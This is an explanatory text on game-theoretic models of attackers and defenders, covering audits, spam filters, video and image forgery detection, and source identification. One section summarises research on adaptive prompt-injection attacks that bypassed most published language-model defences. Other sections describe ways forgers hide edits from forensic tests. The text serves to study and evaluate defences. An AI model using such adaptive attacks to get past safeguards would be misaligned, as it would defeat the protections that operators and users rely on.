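If the marketplace and the fraudster choose at the same time, the marketplace does better by not auditing, whatever the fraudster does, because an audit costs 1 and recovers nothing. The fraudster can work this out, so it attacks and the marketplace gets 1. If the marketplace first commits to auditing every sale, the fraudster refrains and the marketplace gets 2.

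It can do better still by committing to a mixture. If it audits with probability a, an attack earns the fraudster (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a, which is negative once a exceeds 1/2. At a = 0.51 the fraudster refrains, and the marketplace gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. It can come as close to 2.5 as it likes. Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, which makes a = 1/2 the exact solution. Conitzer uses the same game without the story, as do Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. (Their follower gets 1 more in the second row, which doesn't affect any best response.)

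Announcing an audit policy wouldn't be enough. Once the fraudster has chosen, skipping the audit always saves the marketplace 1, so it will skip the audit if it can, and a fraudster who foresees this will attack. The marketplace has to bind itself, for example by paying an outside auditor in advance to check a random half of its sales. It also has to make the policy known, which explains Osborne and Rubinstein's point about tax authorities' audit policies.

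Committing to a pure strategy can hurt the leader, as the 0.30 in the two-tunings game shows. But for mixed strategies, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that the leader's range of possible payoffs is at least as good as the range from equilibria of the simultaneous game. The proof uses the fact that the leader can always commit to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is then still a best response, so if the follower settles ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff.

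The result for the sleeping night guard changes if the officer can commit to an inspection rate in advance. When the two chose at the same time, the guard slept half the time however harsh the punishment. If the officer commits to a rate just high enough to keep the guard awake, the guard never sleeps and the officer's payoff is between 2 and 3, instead of 1.5. A harsher punishment then lets the officer inspect less often. The conclusion that harsher punishment saves effort without reducing offences therefore holds only if the officer cannot commit.

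### When the defender does not know what the attacker has seen

A defender often can't tell whether attackers know its policy, but sometimes it doesn't need to. Korzhyk and colleagues study security games, such as airport patrols, in which the defender spreads a few guards over many targets and the attacker strikes one. They prove that if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the strategy a defender would commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. Such a defender can use the same strategy whether or not attackers know it.

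The payoff may still differ. One of their examples has three targets and one guard. The targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but catching the attacker is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the defender, depending on the target. In the simultaneous equilibrium, the defender guards each target a third of the time, the attacker strikes the targets in the proportions 6:3:2, and the defender gets 6/11, or about 0.55. If the attacker can see the guard's probabilities, the defender does better by guarding the third target very slightly less than the others. The attacker then always strikes there, and the defender gets almost 1.

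In a security game, guarding a target always helps if the attacker strikes it, but an audit only adds to the cost of a fraud, so the marketplace isn't playing a security game. Its best commitment therefore isn't an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, and it needs to know what fraudsters see. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest modelling this uncertainty by assuming that the attacker sees the defender's probabilities with some probability and otherwise has to guess. Auditing half of all sales costs the marketplace 0.5 on average and gains it 2 whenever the policy deters a fraud. Only fraudsters who see the policy can respond to it, so auditing is worthwhile only if the chance that they see it exceeds one in four.

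Even an attacker who watches closely sees only the outcomes of the defender's random choices and has to infer the probabilities. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds that a commitment designed for a follower with perfect information can be far from ideal when the follower has only a limited number of observations. A defender who relies on reputation therefore needs a margin of safety. Suppose a fraudster has seen what happened to ten past sales and attacks if the marketplace audited fewer than five of them. With the marketplace's audit rate of 0.51, this happens 35% of the time, and the marketplace averages 1.79, less than it would get by auditing everything. An audit rate of 0.75 reduces the chance to 2% and raises the average to 2.21.

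### Filters and spammers who choose at the same time

Two models of spam filtering also differ in timing. Brückner and colleagues assume that the filter's owner and the senders choose simultaneously, while Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the senders see the filter before choosing.

Both models use a linear filter with weights w, which flags an email x if its score w·x is positive. The defender trains the filter on n emails. The attacker, a single player who stands for all senders, turns each email x_i into x′_i. In the basic version, which weights every email equally, the two sides minimise these costs:

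Defender: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·x′_i, y_i) + (ρ_D/2) |w|²

Attacker: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w·x′_i, −1) + (ρ_A/2n) Σ |x′_i − x_i|²

The label y_i is +1 for spam and −1 for ordinary mail. The loss ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + e^(−yz)) is small when the score z has the same sign as y and is far from zero. The defender therefore wants to label emails correctly, and the attacker wants every email to pass as ordinary. The parameter ρ_D penalises large weights, a standard precaution against fitting the training emails too closely, and ρ_A determines how heavily the attacker is penalised for altering an email.

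This game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Each side's cost is strictly convex in its own choice, so the average of two choices always has a lower expected cost than a coin toss between them. In the two-tunings game, by contrast, the coin toss did better than the compromise.

Brückner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. For the equilibrium to be unique, the two sides' losses must also have the same curvature, which they call a crucial restriction, and the penalties must be large enough. In the version above, the penalties are large enough when ρ_D · ρ_A ≥ 1. If spam is easy to alter, so that ρ_A is small, the defender must penalize large weights more heavily. There is also a technical condition on how the attacker's costs for different emails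 interact, which this version meets.

A unique equilibrium matters because the game is not zero-sum. If there are two equilibria and each side picks its strategy from a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly. When Brückner and colleagues ran their algorithms from different starting points, the algorithms always reached the same equilibrium if the condition held or was off by a factor of up to 4. At factors of 8 and 16, some runs didn't converge or reached different equilibria.

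They tested the method on four email collections with between 75,000 and 170,000 messages each. They trained two filters, standard logistic regression and its equilibrium version, on 200 spam and 200 ordinary emails. They compared the filters on unaltered mail and on mail that a simulated sender had altered according to the equilibrium. The scores are F-measures, which combine the detection rate with the share of flagged emails that are spam, and a perfect filter scores 1.

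| Collection | Unaltered: standard | Unaltered: equilibrium | Altered: standard | Altered: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email provider** | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| **Mailing lists** | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| **Private mail** | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| **TREC 2007** | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The equilibrium filter was better on altered mail and worse on unaltered mail. For the email provider, it lowered performance by 0.033 when there was no attack and raised it by 0.013 when there was one. On those figures, the filter is worth using only if an attack is more than about 72% likely. For the mailing lists, the threshold is 14%.

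In a second experiment, Brückner and colleagues tested the filters against real changes in spam by training them on old emails and testing them on later ones, split into 20 periods for each collection. Out of 80 comparisons, the equilibrium filter did significantly better than standard logistic regression in 59 and significantly worse in 5. It also beat a filter built for the worst case, in which a spammer may delete up to 25 words to do as much damage as possible, by 57 to 5. This supports their complaint that worst-case filters are built for attacks nobody has a reason to make.

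Mail also changes for reasons other than evasion, so these results don't show that spammers play an equilibrium. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and training took up to 150 times as long. Changing ρ_A had almost no effect on the scores for the more recent emails that Brückner and colleagues had set aside for tuning, so they could not reliably estimate the attacker's costs from those emails.

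### Filters that spammers can study

Brückner and Scheffer warn that a defender may be ill-advised to play the simultaneous equilibrium if the attacker can probe the filter, if the attacker doesn't play the equilibrium, or if there is more than one. In their Stackelberg version, the defender commits to w, and the sender sees it and minimises the attacker's cost. The best alteration has the form

x′_i = x_i + τ_i w, where τ_i is negative.

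The sender moves each email in the direction opposite to the filter's weight vector w, because that lowers the score most for a given amount of change. How far the email moves depends on the sender's loss. In the simplest case, the loss is the score, and τ_i is −1/ρ_A for every email. Each score then falls by |w|²/ρ_A. For example, if w = (2, 1) and ρ_A = 10, each score falls by 0.5.

Doubling the weights to (4, 2) doubles every original score but quadruples the fall, to 2. A defender who moves at the same time as the sender treats the altered emails as given and ignores this effect. A defender who moves first takes the effect into account, and so has an extra reason to keep the weights small. This defender also requires higher scores for spam in training. A support vector machine, another common linear classifier, is normally trained to score spam at least 1 and ordinary mail at most −1.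 Brückner and Scheffer show that the Stackelberg version raises both targets by |w|²/ρ_A, which leaves room for the fall.

The Stackelberg model doesn't require a unique equilibrium, and the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the defender's strategy can respond to it directly, whereas in a simultaneous game the attacker would need the payoffs to predict it. The defender still has to know the attacker's payoffs. The model may also be too pessimistic in assuming that the attacker sees the defender's strategy. Brückner and colleagues note that email providers and credit card companies don't publish full details of their security measures.

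Kantarcioglu and colleagues had reversed the order and let the attacker commit first. Brückner and Scheffer object that the attacker then reveals how future data will change before the defender chooses a model. The objection is fair for a new filter, but less so for one its owner retrains after each wave of spam.

On the same four collections, the Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss beat standard logistic regression in 57 of 80 comparisons and lost in 5. Against the simultaneous-equilibrium filter, it won 16 and lost 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. Anticipating an attacker made far more difference than the assumed order of play. But the spammers had written their emails years earlier and hadn't studied the filters under test, so the experiment couldn't show how the two game-theoretic filters would compare against an attacker who moved second.

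### When the attacker's payoffs are uncertain

In all these models, the defender knows what the attacker wants. A Bayesian game relaxes this assumption. Each player has a type, hidden from the others, that determines their payoffs or abilities. The players share initial probabilities for the types, called the prior. A player's strategy specifies what each of their possible types would do. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type's choice maximises its expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other players' types and what those types do. Harsanyi's explanation of mixed equilibria uses a Bayesian game.

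In the two-tunings game, suppose some attackers can use only method 1, while the rest can use either method. If a quarter are limited to method 1, the others use it with probability 2/9, which brings its overall share to the usual 5/12. The defender still mixes evenly and catches 0.55 of attacks. But if half are limited to method 1, its share can't fall to 5/12. The flexible attackers all use method 2, and the defender's best response is to use tuning 1 every time. This catches 0.9 of the limited attackers and 0.3 of the flexible ones, or 0.60 on average. The flexible attackers are caught less often than they would be if every attacker were flexible.

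Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, study a game in which the defender predicts a number instead of a label and has only a prior over the attacker's objective. They give conditions under which the game has a unique equilibrium.

Forensic analysts can use a Bayesian game to identify the camera that took a picture. They can also face different opponents at different stages of a case. In *Threat Models and Games for Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, Barni and Tondi (2017) use separate games for analysis that guides an investigation and for evidence that has to withstand a lawsuit, because they expect the attacker's goals and actions to differ greatly between the two.

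### Testing a defence against attackers who respond

Order of play also affects how researchers should test a detector. Testing it only on attacks designed beforehand gives the defender the last move. If the test contains only method 1 attacks, for example, tuning 1 scores 0.90 and the even mix scores 0.55. Once attackers know the defence and respond, tuning 1 drops to 0.30 while the even mix stays at 0.55, so the test ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

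Researchers distinguish adaptive attackers from non-adaptive ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), on AI systems that browse the web, defines a non-adaptive attacker as one who doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed attack. Its adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but cannot access the model's weights. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's Gemini models, accepts non-adaptive tests as a baseline but warns that a real attacker who knows the deployed defence will probably optimise against it.

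The order of moves and what each player knows can matter enormously. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

An adaptive test can still overrate a defence if the attack is weak, as happened when the averaging attack was used on mixtures of image classifiers. It can also underrate a defence if the attacker is given information that a real attacker couldn't get. For example, the even mix of tunings will appear to catch only 0.25 of attacks if the tester reveals every draw. If the defender can keep the draws secret in practice, the tester should reveal only the probabilities, and the measured catch rate will be 0.55.

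## What has game theory shown about forging and authenticating images and video?

In media forensics, the defender is an investigator with an image or video of doubtful origin, and the attacker is a forger. Editing leaves statistical traces in a file, and investigators build tests to detect them. A forger who knows about a trace can remove it, but removing it may leave another, which the investigator can then look for.

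Barni, Stamm and Tondi (2018), in *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, describe the contest between forgers and investigators as a never-ending loop whose outcome is hard to foresee. Investigators often respond to a new hiding method by retraining their detector on examples of it. Barni and colleagues object that this assumes the forger will keep attacking the old detector. They recommend modelling both sides' choices as a game and judging a detector by its performance at equilibrium.

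### What a perfect forgery would require

Böhme and Kirchner (2012), in *Counter-Forensics*, define counter-forensics as the art and science of impeding or misleading the forensic analysis of images. They count an attack on a forensic algorithm as successful if it changes the algorithm's verdict, preserves the image's meaning, and can be found with a reasonable amount of computation.

An attack that fools one algorithm may fail against another. To cover every possible algorithm, Böhme and Kirchner compare the probability P₀(I) of getting image I from a genuine source with the probability P₁(I) of getting it from the forger. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

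D(P₀, P₁) = Σ P₀(I) log [P₀(I) / P₁(I)],

where the sum runs over all possible images. An attack is ε-reliable if this divergence is at most ε. If it is zero, forged and genuine images come from the same distribution, and no analysis can do better than guessing.

For example, suppose the only useful evidence is a trace that appears in 10% of genuine images and 60% of forgeries. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.1 log(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.79 bits. If the forger hides the trace so that only 15% of forgeries show it, the divergence falls to about 0.016 bits. An investigator who accepts 10% false positives can then catch at most 15% of the forgeries, whatever test they use.

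Neither side can calculate the divergence for real pictures. There are far too many possible images to estimate the probabilities by sampling, and good forgeries take a lot of manual work, so researchers have few to sample. Both sides use simplified models of what genuine images look like, and Böhme and Kirchner call the contest a "competition for the best image model". (Barni and Tondi's *The Source Identification Game* (2013) instead derives an equilibrium for an idealised source.)

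One example shows how a forger can defeat one model and still be exposed by a slightly better one. Most digital cameras measure only red, green or blue light at each pixel and fill in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. This creates a regular pattern of dependence between pixels, which editing tends to destroy. In an experiment with 1,000 images, a detector for this pattern perfectly separated the originals from manipulated copies. The forger then recreated the pattern by imitating the camera's filling-in step, and every manipulated copy passed. But many of the copies scored higher than real photographs usually do, probably because cameras process an image further after filling in the colours. An investigator who noticed this could treat very high scores as suspicious too.

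Investigators can't rely on keeping their tests secret. Böhme and Kirchner point out that evidence in a public court has to withstand scrutiny by independent experts, who would learn how the tests work. So it is reasonable to assume, as most game models of forensics do, that the forger knows which tests exist.

### The trace left by deleted frames

*Temporal Forensics and Anti-Forensics for Motion Compensated Video* (Stamm, Lin and Liu, 2012) applies game theory to a forger who deletes frames from a video, for instance to remove a person from surveillance footage. Stamm's doctoral thesis, *Digital Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics* (2012), gives the method and results in detail.

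The trace comes from video compression. An encoder divides a video into short groups of frames and stores the first frame of each group in full. It predicts the others from nearby frames in the same group by estimating how blocks of the picture have moved. For each predicted frame, it stores these movements, called motion vectors, and the prediction error, which is the difference between the actual frame and the prediction.

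To delete frames, a forger has to decompress the video and compress it again. The remaining frames shift position, so each new group contains frames from two of the old groups. When the encoder predicts a frame from one that used to belong to a different group, the error is unusually large. If all groups have the same length, this happens once per group. Stamm considers only the frames that the encoder predicts from earlier ones, and models their errors as

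e₂(n) = e₁(n − n_D) · (1 + s(n)).

Here e₁ is the sequence of errors before the deletion, e₂ is the sequence after it, and n_D is the shift that the deletion causes. The trace s(n) equals a positive constant β once per group and zero otherwise. If every error was 4 before the deletion, each group has three such frames, and β is 0.5, then the new sequence is 6, 4, 4, 6, 4, 4, and so on.

An investigator doesn't have the original errors but can estimate them by replacing each observed error with the median of itself and its two neighbours. In the example this gives 4 everywhere, and subtracting it from the observed errors leaves 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0. The test then measures how strongly the remainder repeats at the rate expected from the length of the groups. It caught at least 85% of forgeries whose makers had not tried to hide anything, with a false positive rate below 5%.

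### How the forger hides the deletion

The forger can't easily make the large errors smaller, because the encoder already predicts each frame as well as it can. But the forger can easily make the other errors larger by choosing worse motion vectors for those frames until their errors match the large ones and the sequence becomes 6, 6, 6, 6. The picture hardly changes, because a video player adds the stored error back to the bad prediction and recovers the frame. At full strength, this method reduced Stamm's test to little better than guessing.

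The worse motion vectors are also evidence, because they no longer match the movement in the scene. An investigator can decompress the video, estimate the movement again and measure how far the stored vectors are from the new ones. In Stamm's experiment, this second test caught every disguised video with no false positives when the genuine videos came from an encoder that searches exhaustively for the best vectors. Many real encoders use faster searches that don't always find the best vectors. With one of these, the test had to allow more false positives to work.

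The forger's choice in the game is a hiding strength k between 0 and 1, which sets the target for the errors:

target = k · (fully hidden sequence) + (1 − k) · (unhidden sequence).

At k = 0.4, the errors of 4 rise to 4.8 and the large errors stay at 6. This leaves part of the original trace but requires much less tampering with the motion vectors.

The investigator flags a video if either of two tests does, and may flag at most a share ξ of genuine videos. The investigator chooses how to divide this allowance of false alarms, assigning η to the test for editing and the rest to the test for hiding. In the app store and spam models, each false alarm reduced the defender's payoff. Here false alarms don't reduce the investigator's payoff, but their rate can't exceed ξ.

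The investigator's payoff is the probability of flagging a forged video. The forger's payoff is the negative of that probability, minus a penalty for any visible damage. Because this way of hiding the forgery causes almost no visible damage, Stamm sets the penalty to zero, which makes the game zero-sum.

### The equilibrium ROC curve

Stamm had no formula for the detection probabilities, so Stamm derived the payoffs from experiments with 36 standard test videos. For each total allowance, Stamm looked for the division η that gives the investigator the highest detection rate when the forger responds with the best k.

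When the investigator may wrongly flag up to 8.3% of genuine videos (three of 36), the forger hides the forgery at strength 0.4 and the investigator uses the whole allowance on the test for hiding. The investigator then catches 14 of 36 forgeries, or 38.9%. According to Stamm, either test alone had scored higher at the same false positive rate, but only against forgers who hid nothing or hid at full strength.

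Repeating the calculation for every allowance gives what Stamm calls the Nash equilibrium ROC curve. It differs from an ordinary ROC curve in that the forger adjusts the hiding strength at each point. The investigator catches fewer than half the forgeries with an allowance of 10% or less, but at least 85% of them with an allowance of about 15% or more.

These are the strengths that Stamm reports for the forger. Where there are several, they serve the forger equally well.

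| False-alarm allowance | Genuine videos flagged, out of 36 | Forger's hiding strength |
|---|---|---|
| **2.8%** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **5.6%** | 2 | 0.7 |
| **8.3%** | 3 | 0.4 |
| **11.1%** | 4 | 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 |
| **13.9%** | 5 | 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 |
| **16.7%** | 6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 |

In every row, the investigator gives the whole allowance to the test for hiding. The test for editing quickly loses power as the forger hides more, while the test for hiding works even when the forger hides only a little. The investigator still uses the test for editing, but only to flag videos that score higher than every genuine one. This discourages the forger from hiding too little.

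Stamm concludes that the forger should hide less as the allowance grows. The table broadly supports this, though the pattern is uneven. Each row differs from the next by a single genuine video, and with so few videos the exact strengths mean little.

### Are these strategies really in equilibrium?

Stamm lets the investigator move first and the forger respond, and calls the result a Nash equilibrium, but this procedure doesn't always produce one. In the two-tunings game, for instance, it would lead to tuning 1 and method 2, which isn't an equilibrium.

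To confirm an equilibrium, Stamm would also have to show that the investigator can't gain by changing η while the forger keeps the chosen k. An equivalent check is to reverse the order of play and see whether the detection rate stays the same. Stamm reports neither check. It is safest to read the 38.9% as a guarantee for an investigator who fixes one division of the allowance and assumes the forger knows it. An investigator who chose among several divisions at random, and kept the choice secret, could guarantee at least as much and perhaps more.

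The game also leaves out most of what the two sides could do. The forger has one hiding method and chooses only its strength, and the investigator has two tests and chooses only their thresholds. Böhme and Kirchner describe other options for both sides. A forger can compress a picture heavily, which destroys faint traces and looks innocent because people compress pictures all the time. An investigator can respond by asking for the original file. A forger can also display or print the forgery and photograph it again, so that the new file comes straight from a camera. Stamm's curve therefore shows how well these two tests do against this one hiding method, and a new method on either side could change it.

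### The same contest with simultaneous moves

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Forensics and counter anti-forensics of video inter-frame forgery*, dropped the assumption that the investigator moves first, because a forger usually has to choose without knowing what the investigator will do. They kept Stamm's strategies and payoffs but let both sides randomise.

They also replaced both tests. The new test for editing finds the position of the largest prediction error in each group of frames and measures how consistent that position is across groups. The score is 1 if the position is the same in every group and 0 if the largest errors are spread equally over all positions. With 20 groups and four positions, a video with 14 of its largest errors at one position and two at each of the others would score 0.36.

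An earlier version of this test wrongly flagged a genuine video, "Bridge-close", because the first error in every group happened to be slightly larger than the rest. Kang and colleagues therefore count a position only if the largest error in the group is more than 1.5 times the smallest. Otherwise they substitute a random position, which breaks up accidental patterns.

Their test for hiding works because the forger has changed how the encoder predicts the frames but has barely changed the frames themselves. If the investigator compresses the video again in the normal way, the regular large errors come back. The test compares the editing score of the errors stored in the file with the score of the recalculated ones. A genuine video gets about the same score both times, while a disguised forgery's score might rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Even when the encoder used a fast search, this test separated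 genuine videos from fully disguised ones perfectly, while Stamm's motion-vector test was 90.1% accurate.

Kang and colleagues used 32 genuine videos and made 352 forgeries by deleting between one and 11 frames from the start of each. The forger could choose any of 11 strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Let u_ij be the detection rate when the investigator uses division i and the forger uses strength j, and let x_i be the probability of choosing division i. The investigator's best mixture solves a linear program:

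maximize v

subject to Σ_i x_i u_ij ≥ v for every strength j, with the x_i non-negative and summing to 1.

The largest possible v is the value of the game. Computers solve such programs quickly. The same program with the roles reversed gives the forger's mixed strategy.

They first tried a pair of older tests, the earlier version of the test for editing and Stamm's motion-vector test. With an allowance of 12.5%, this game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In the mixed equilibrium, the two sides choose as follows:

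| Player | Choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigator** | 3.1% of false alarms to the test for editing | 0.663 |
| **Investigator** | All 12.5% to the test for editing | 0.337 |
| **Forger** | Strength 0.2 | 0.620 |
| **Forger** | Strength 0.9 | 0.190 |
| **Forger** | Strength 1.0 | 0.190 |

The investigator catches 87.5% of forgeries on average. The forger usually hides lightly but sometimes at or near full strength, so no single division of the allowance works well against both.

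This result is relevant to the doubt about Stamm's solution because one of the two tests here was Stamm's and the forger used the same hiding method, yet the game had no pure equilibrium. Stamm's own game had a different test for editing, so it may still have a pure equilibrium, but an analyst can't assume that it does. Comparing the 87.5% directly with Stamm's detection rates also wouldn't isolate the effect of the order of play, because Kang and colleagues changed the videos and the encoder as well.

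With the new tests, the investigator caught every forgery at an allowance of 6.3%, whatever strength the forger chose, and 90.1% at an allowance of 3.1%. A forger who hides the original trace lightly leaves enough of it for the first test to detect, while heavier hiding creates a large difference that the second test detects. With these better tests, the investigator, at least, no longer needed to randomise.

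I doubt the investigator would do as well in practice. An allowance of 6.3% means two false alarms in 32 videos, which is consistent with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 21%. Six of the 32 videos are parts of a single recording, and the detection rates come from the same videos that set the thresholds. The forger also used a hiding method designed before the new tests existed. A forger who knew about the tests would look for a different method, perhaps one that altered the frames themselves, and the loop that Barni and colleagues describe would start again.

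Randomising also raises a difficulty in court, because two examiners who draw their thresholds at random could reach different conclusions about the same video using the same tools. A defendant would have good reason to object, even if the procedure catches more forgers on average.

### Copying a camera's fingerprint

Forensic games have also dealt with identifying which camera took a picture. Tiny differences between the cells of a camera's image sensor leave a faint noise pattern in every photograph the camera takes. An investigator can estimate the pattern from pictures known to come from the camera, then test whether a disputed picture contains it.

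A forger can copy one camera's pattern into a picture from another, perhaps to incriminate the first camera's owner. Böhme and Kirchner describe an experiment in which the forger removed a Canon S70's pattern from its pictures, then inserted the pattern of a Canon S45. The altered pictures matched the S45's pattern strongly, as genuine S45 pictures do. A forger without access to the imitated camera can estimate its pattern from pictures its owner has published. This is riskier, because an investigator who has the same pictures can check whether the forger used them.

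Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Game theoretic analysis of camera source identification*, objected that tests for a camera's noise pattern don't consider that it might be forged, and that forgers' methods seldom account for the traces they leave. In *A Framework of Camera Source Identification Bayesian Game* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the investigator has a second test that looks for unusually high noise. Unlike the earlier check, it doesn't require the pictures from which the forger copied the pattern. If a picture's own noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the forger adds an independent pattern with a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24.

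The forger therefore faces the same kind of choice as in the games about video forgery. A strong copied pattern is more likely to pass the first test but also more likely to set off the second. Zeng and colleagues solve the game in mixed strategies and report equilibrium ROC curves, both for a game in which each side knows the other's situation and for a Bayesian game in which the two sides have different information. In their simulations, the difference in information markedly affected how many forgeries the investigator caught.

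A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose some investigators have the noise test and others don't, and that these are the probabilities of catching a forgery:

| | Weak copied pattern | Strong copied pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the noise test** | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| **With the noise test** | 0.65 | 0.80 |

A forger who knows which investigator they face uses a strong pattern against the first, who catches them with probability 0.10, and a weak pattern against the second, who catches them with probability 0.65.

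If the forger knows only that half of all investigators have the noise test, a weak pattern is caught 62.5% of the time on average and a strong one 45%, so the forger uses a strong one. Investigators with the test then catch 80% of forgeries instead of 65%. This agrees with Dritsoula and colleagues' finding that the second sensor was most valuable while the intruder didn't know about it. If nine in ten investigators have the test, the forger does better with a weak pattern. The investigators without the test then catch 60% instead of 10%, because the forger believes they probably have it.

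### Generated images and the difference between training and solving

Böhme and Kirchner also include computer-generated images in their framework, as a separate class. An investigator can compare the distribution of these images with that of photographs, just as with edited images.

In 2018, Barni and colleagues warned that generative adversarial networks (GANs) could learn to produce images with convincing forensic traces as well as a convincing appearance. Researchers had already built one that removed the traces of median filtering, a common way of smoothing pictures. A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. If D(x) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to image x being real, the standard payoff is

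V = E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))].

The discriminator is trained to maximize V and the generator to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator sets D(x) to P_real(x) / (P_real(x) + P_generated(x)). For an image three times as likely to be real as generated, D(x) would be 0.75. If both networks could represent any function, the game would have an equilibrium in which the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and D(x) is always 1/2. The divergence between the two distributions would then be zero, as Böhme and Kirchner require of a perfectly reliable attack.

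Training a GAN may not reach this equilibrium. The training program repeatedly improves each network a little against the current version of the other, so the two networks can cycle without settling, like the spammers and filters of Dalvi and colleagues. Even if they settle, the generator has learned to fool only one discriminator, with a particular design and particular training images. An investigator who trains a different detector on the finished generator's output may still find traces in it.

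The same caution applies to any detector of synthetic images, video or audio trained against a generator. A high detection rate at the end of training shows how well the detector does against the last generator it was trained on. To test whether the two are near equilibrium, researchers can freeze the detector and train a new generator against it, then freeze the original generator and train a new detector against that. If either new network does much better than the one it replaces, the original pair was not near equilibrium. Stamm's calculation covers only half of this test, since it lets the forger respond to the investigator but not the reverse. Kang and colleagues' linear program covers both halves, but only for the 11 hiding strengths and the few thresholds they listed in advance.

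## What can no detector achieve against a bounded attacker?

The results on forged video held only for particular tests and one way of hiding the forgery. Barni and Tondi's *The Source Identification Game* avoids this limitation for a simplified kind of data. Barni and Tondi fix only how much the attacker may change and how rare false positives must be, then work out which detector is best and when even it fails.

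The data are long sequences of symbols, such as pixel values. Ordinary sequences come from a source X, which draws each symbol independently with probabilities P_X. The attacker starts with a sequence from another source, Y, with probabilities P_Y, and alters it so that the defender accepts it as coming from X. The distortion budget L limits the average change per symbol. If the symbols are 0 and 1 and each flip counts as 1, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker flip up to 100 of every 1,000 symbols.

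The solution uses three quantities. The empirical distribution of a sequence is the share of each symbol in it, so 1,000 coin tosses with 600 heads have the empirical distribution 0.6 heads and 0.4 tails. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Böhme and Kirchner used to compare genuine and forged images, here measures how unlikely a source is to produce a given empirical distribution. For a source with probabilities Q, the chance that n symbols have the empirical distribution P is at most 2^(−nD(P, Q)), where D(P, Q) is the divergence of P from Q in bits. For a fair coin and 60% heads, the divergence is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5), or about 0.029 bits, so the probability of exactly 600 heads in 1,000 tosses is at most 2^(−29). The true probability is somewhat lower, but the difference matters less as n grows.

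The last quantity is the error exponent. If the probability of an error falls as 2^(−en) for a sequence of n symbols, the exponent is e, and every 1/e extra symbols halve the probability. If the exponent is zero, the probability doesn't fall exponentially as sequences get longer.

The defender must keep the false positive rate at or below 2^(−λn), for a chosen λ. Within that limit, the defender tries to minimise the probability of a false negative and the attacker tries to maximise it, so the game is zero-sum.

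### One detector is best against every attack

Barni and Tondi let the defender look only at how often each symbol occurs, so a detector is a list of the empirical distributions it accepts. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) summarises the solution and extends it to a defender who has only examples from X.

If a detector rejects the distribution P, it gives a false positive whenever X produces P, which happens with probability roughly 2^(−nD(P, P_X)). The detector can therefore reject P without exceeding its false-positive limit only if D(P, P_X) is at least about λ.

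It can also afford to reject all such distributions at once. With k different symbols, a sequence of length n has at most (n + 1)^k possible empirical distributions, so rejecting many of them multiplies the false positive rate by at most that number. This factor grows far more slowly than 2^(λn), so it doesn't affect the exponent. The best detector accepts P exactly when

D(P, P_X) < λ − k log₂(n + 1)/n.

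The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving the simple rule that the defender accepts whatever lies within divergence λ of P_X.

This detector rejects everything that any permitted detector could reject, so no other has fewer false negatives, whatever the attacker does. The defender doesn't need to know P_Y or the attacker's budget. An attacker who expects a rational defender to use this rule only has to find the alteration within the budget that brings the symbol frequencies closest to P_X.

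A game is dominance solvable if repeatedly removing dominated strategies leaves each player with a single choice, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Barni and Tondi consider dominance solvability a firmer basis for prediction than Nash equilibrium alone. They call the defender's rule strictly dominant, but they prove only that no permitted rule does better, which is weak dominance. Other equilibria might therefore exist, although in a zero-sum game they would all give the same payoffs.

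Neither side needs to randomise. In the two-tunings game, the defender randomised because each tuning was better against a different method. Here one rule is at least as good as the others against every attack, so the defender gains nothing by hiding it. The attacker gains nothing by being unpredictable either, because the defender's rule doesn't depend on what the attacker does.

This conclusion relies on the defender ignoring the order of the symbols. Suppose Y produces 800 ones in 1,000 symbols and the attacker turns the first 300 ones into zeros. The sequence now has the frequencies of a fair coin, but it begins with several hundred zeros in a row. A detector that used the order would catch this, so against such a detector the attacker should choose at random which ones to alter. Turning each one into a zero with probability 3/8 produces a sequence with the same distribution as fair coin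 tosses, since 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. No detector can then do better than guessing. This attack changes 30% of the symbols on average and sometimes slightly more, so it needs a budget just above 0.3.

### When the attacker can always get through

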